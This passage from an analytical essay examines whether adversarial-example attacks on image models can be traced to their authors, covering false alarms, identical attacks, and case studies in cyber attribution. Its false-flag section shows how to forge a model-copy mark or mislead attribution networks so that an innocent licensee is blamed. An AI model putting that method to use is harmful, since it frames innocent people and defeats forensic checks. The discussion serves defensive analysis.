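Moving last makes it too easy for an investigator to find something. The investigator could always write a test that flags only this image, and the result would mean nothing. Trying many reasonable tests is a less obvious version of the same mistake. If each of 20 independent tests wrongly flags 5% of ordinary images, an ordinary image has a 64% chance of failing at least one of them (1 − 0.95²⁰). The investigator should therefore check the final test on ordinary images that weren't used to design it, including some that the model got wrong.

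Reanalysis cannot find evidence that isn't in the pixels. A trace of several thousand queries contains far more data than one image, so Gao and colleagues' argument is much stronger for traces. Even so, the fourth premise is too strong. An investigator might still recognise one particular past attack, even though it is very hard to build a detector that withstands every future attack at a tolerable rate of false alarms.

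### How false alarms affect attribution

Detection still matters to attribution because most attribution methods will name a source for any image, including an ordinary one. In the earlier example of a website with a million images, the detector raised 10,094 alarms, of which 95 were real attacks. Suppose an attribution method identifies the right surrogate for 90% of real attacks. If the company ran this method on every alarm, it would identify the right surrogate for about 85 of them, or 0.85%.

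In nearly all its errors, the method would assign a source to an image that nobody had attacked. If it chose among the company's twelve licensed copies and its errors were evenly spread, it would falsely implicate each customer more than 800 times.

The table shows how much the result depends on which images the method receives.

| Images given to the attribution method | Share that are attacks | Share with the right source named |
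|---|---|---|
| All 10,094 alarms | 0.94% | 0.85% |
| About 370 alarms from a detector with very few false alarms | 27% | 24% |
| About 140 alarms from a queue of doubtful cases | 68% | 61% |
| Confirmed attacks | 100% | 90% |
| Confirmed attacks, with 60% of the surrogates in the candidate set | 100% | 54% |

The second row uses the rates that Wan and Yang measured for VoteAlign on attacks that did not try to evade it.

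The third row uses the numbers from the phishing detector described earlier, where 100 of the 4,600 uncertain samples were adversarial. If the website's original detector checked only those 4,600, it would raise 95 real alarms and 45 false ones. The detector is no more accurate than before, but checking only uncertain samples excludes most ordinary inputs. An attacker can avoid being checked by making the model confidently wrong, as many gradient attacks do.

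In the last row, 40 of every 100 attacks come from surrogates missing from the candidate set, so the method must be wrong about all of them. It is right about 54 of the other 60. An investigator cannot tell which 46 of the 100 answers are wrong. If the method could return "unknown" for half of the 40 without changing its other answers, it would attribute 80 attacks, 54 of them (68%) correctly.

Better attribution methods can't make up for poor detection. A perfect attribution method would raise the figure in the first row from 0.85% to only 0.94%, whereas confirming the attacks before attributing them raises it to 90%.

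### Two people, one image

The fifth premise would remain a problem even if detection were perfect. Suppose Ana and Ben, who have never met, each download the same public model and the same photograph, then run FGSM with the same label and a budget of 8/255. FGSM takes no other inputs, so their images are identical in every pixel. Yao and colleagues describe attacks in general similarly, as the product of an input, a model and an often simple, deterministic procedure.

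Any analysis of the image takes pixels and returns an answer. Given the same pixels, it must return the same answer, so it will name Ana for both images or Ben for both. If the two are equally likely to be the attacker, it will be right half the time, however much computing power it uses. With forty equally likely suspects, it will be right one time in forty. In terms of probability,

odds of Ana over Ben after seeing the image = odds before × P(image if Ana did it) / P(image if Ben did it).

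The fraction on the right is 1, so the image leaves the odds exactly where they were. Only other evidence can change them.

Adding randomness to the attack doesn't help identify the attacker. If Ana and Ben both use PGD with random starting points, their images will differ, but any given image is as likely to be Ana's as Ben's, so the fraction is still 1.

Randomness can help confirm a suspicion, though. If the police find a script on Ana's laptop that reproduces the image exactly, including its random start, someone else is very unlikely to have produced the same image independently. With FGSM, such a script would be much weaker evidence, because anyone with the model and the photograph could write one.

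The thought experiment shows that no method can always identify the person from the input, but some inputs may still contain clues. For example, Ana may start from a photograph that only she has, leave her camera's details in the file, or use a private surrogate model that few people can access.

Marked copies give suspects different versions of the model, so the fraction is no longer 1. But the marks can only distinguish people who hold different copies. Like Ana and Ben, the forty people at the hospital who can open the same licensed filter can't be told apart this way.

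### False flags

An attacker can also choose a surrogate to implicate somebody. Suppose a contractor with a grudge against the hospital copies its licensed filter and uses the copy to build an attack. As with any stolen copy, even a perfect tracing method would point to the hospital, and the company might cancel the hospital's licence. The deception becomes more convincing as people trust the method more. An attacker who wants to implicate a competitor that publishes its models doesn't need to steal anything.

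An attacker can forge some marks without having the copy they belong to. In the earlier example of random masks, the investigator accused the copy whose masked pixels had changed least. Copy A masks the second and fourth pixels, copy B the first and fourth, and copy C the third and sixth. The perturbation (0.03, 0, −0.02, 0, 0.03, 0.01) left both of copy A's masked pixels unchanged, so the investigator accused copy A.

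Suppose the attacker owns copy A but knows copy B's mask. They can leave the first pixel alone and change the second, which has no effect on copy A:

(0, 0.02, −0.02, 0, 0.03, 0.01)

The average change is now 0.01 at A's masked pixels, 0 at B's and 0.015 at C's, so the investigator accuses B. The attack loses whatever the first pixel contributed, but it may still work. Buyers aren't supposed to know each other's masks, so this trick requires a leaked mask.

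Networks that infer the method or the surrogate may be easier to mislead. An attacker who can obtain such a network can look for a perturbation that makes the target misclassify the input and also makes the network attribute the attack to a source the attacker chose. Researchers have mostly tested these networks on attacks that weren't designed to mislead them.

Investigators of network intrusions have the same problem. Rid and Buchanan write that language clues are fairly easy to fake in a sophisticated false-flag operation, and working hours are easy to fake too, yet investigators use both. For example, the security company Kaspersky considered language clues when it described the spyware Careto in 2014. Its developers had used computers with Spanish settings, imitated the web addresses of Spanish newspapers and left Spanish slang in the code. Anyone can change a computer's language settings,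 but Kaspersky's researchers thought a non-native speaker would be very unlikely to use such slang.

The best protection against a false flag is to look for independent clues that would be hard to forge together. An attacker can easily choose a surrogate that implicates someone else, but would find it harder to make the account and payment records implicate the same innocent person.

A false flag can be more effective when it matches what investigators already expect. Rid and Buchanan imagine Saudi investigators who trace an attack to local Shia activists and are tempted to assume, without enough evidence, that Iran gave the orders. An attacker who knows whom the investigators already suspect will find that suspect the easiest to frame.

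### Attribution in other cyberattacks

Rid and Buchanan treat attribution as a matter of degree and divide it into three levels. The technical level concerns how the attack worked, the operational level concerns its overall design and the attacker's profile, and the strategic level concerns who was responsible and why. Certainty usually decreases from the technical level to the strategic one.

For an adversarial example, the method and the surrogate belong to the technical level, a link between several incidents belongs to the operational level, and the person or organisation responsible belongs to the strategic level. The fifth premise therefore describes a gap that exists in most cyberattacks. Rid and Buchanan write that "Exploit code rarely reveals motivation."

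Two of their cases show how investigators have closed this gap. In 1998, US officials discovered a series of intrusions, later called Moonlight Maze, into the Defense Department, NASA, universities and other organisations. Officials started with digital traces, then added intercepted communications, human sources and past aerial or satellite images of suspected buildings, which might show newly installed communications equipment. This wider evidence let them attribute the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty.

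In the other case, Nathaniel Hartley, a researcher at the security company CrowdStrike, noticed in 2014 that someone using the nickname "cpyy" was involved in several coordinated break-ins. Registration records connected the nickname to a man named Chen Ping. An online photo album contained pictures of military hats, equipment and a building. Hartley located the building in Shanghai, where it was the headquarters of a Chinese army unit. Rid and Buchanan find this evidence convincing, although they report that some leading security firms are sceptical of research into online identities.

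Technical evidence is most useful when few people could have produced it. Rid and Buchanan write that some malicious code is so widespread that it no longer helps to identify anyone, and that some suppliers provide the same software to several groups. By contrast, researchers were reasonably certain that the same people wrote Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iranian nuclear equipment, and the spying program Duqu, because the two shared important parts that were not widely available. A public CLIP encoder likewise doesn't help to identify an attacker, but a surrogate that only a few people could have used may narrow the search considerably.

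Egloff writes in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* that states have become better at attributing cyberattacks and that much of the significant activity now has a known source, although the work is still tedious. This gives only limited grounds for optimism about adversarial examples, because a query-free attack may consist of one upload, whereas an intrusion may last for months and involve servers, stolen files and repeated visits. Rid and Buchanan also observe that the resources for an investigation often depend on the damage, and that states with capable intelligence agencies are better placed to investigate than even very capable companies. Few companies would therefore mount an investigation as large as Moonlight Maze over one forbidden picture that got through a filter.

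### Documented attacks on machine-learning systems

Standards for adversarial machine learning cover attribution in much less detail. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its development or use, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, but not by the attacker's identity. That omission is reasonable in a guide to managing risk, but it leaves investigators without standard terms for an attack's source or for the strength of the evidence identifying it.

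The documented cases offer little evidence about how well attribution works. Vassilev and colleagues mention several from ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems. In one, researchers trained a substitute for the model that Proofpoint used to protect email, and used what they learned from it to evade the real system. In another, researchers found a universal way to evade a malware detector made by Cylance. In both cases the researchers reported their own work, so nobody had to trace them.

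In the phishing study, which involved real attackers, researchers identified the editing techniques by inspecting the images manually. This is attribution at the technical level. An investigator looking for the people responsible would probably learn more from the phishing pages than from the altered pixels, because the pages have to be hosted on a server and the stolen passwords have to be sent somewhere.

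One case did lead to a named suspect. ID.me, a US company that verifies identities by face recognition, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. People wore masks, or used deepfakes or other people's pictures, to claim unemployment benefits. In 2022, federal prosecutors accused a New Jersey man of wearing various wigs to evade ID.me's face recognition and using the service to verify fake driving licences as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

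Vassilev and colleagues do not report what evidence identified him. This kind of fraud gives investigators leads beyond the pictures, because someone has to collect the money. The pictures were also unusually revealing for an attack on an image model, because they showed his own face under the wigs.
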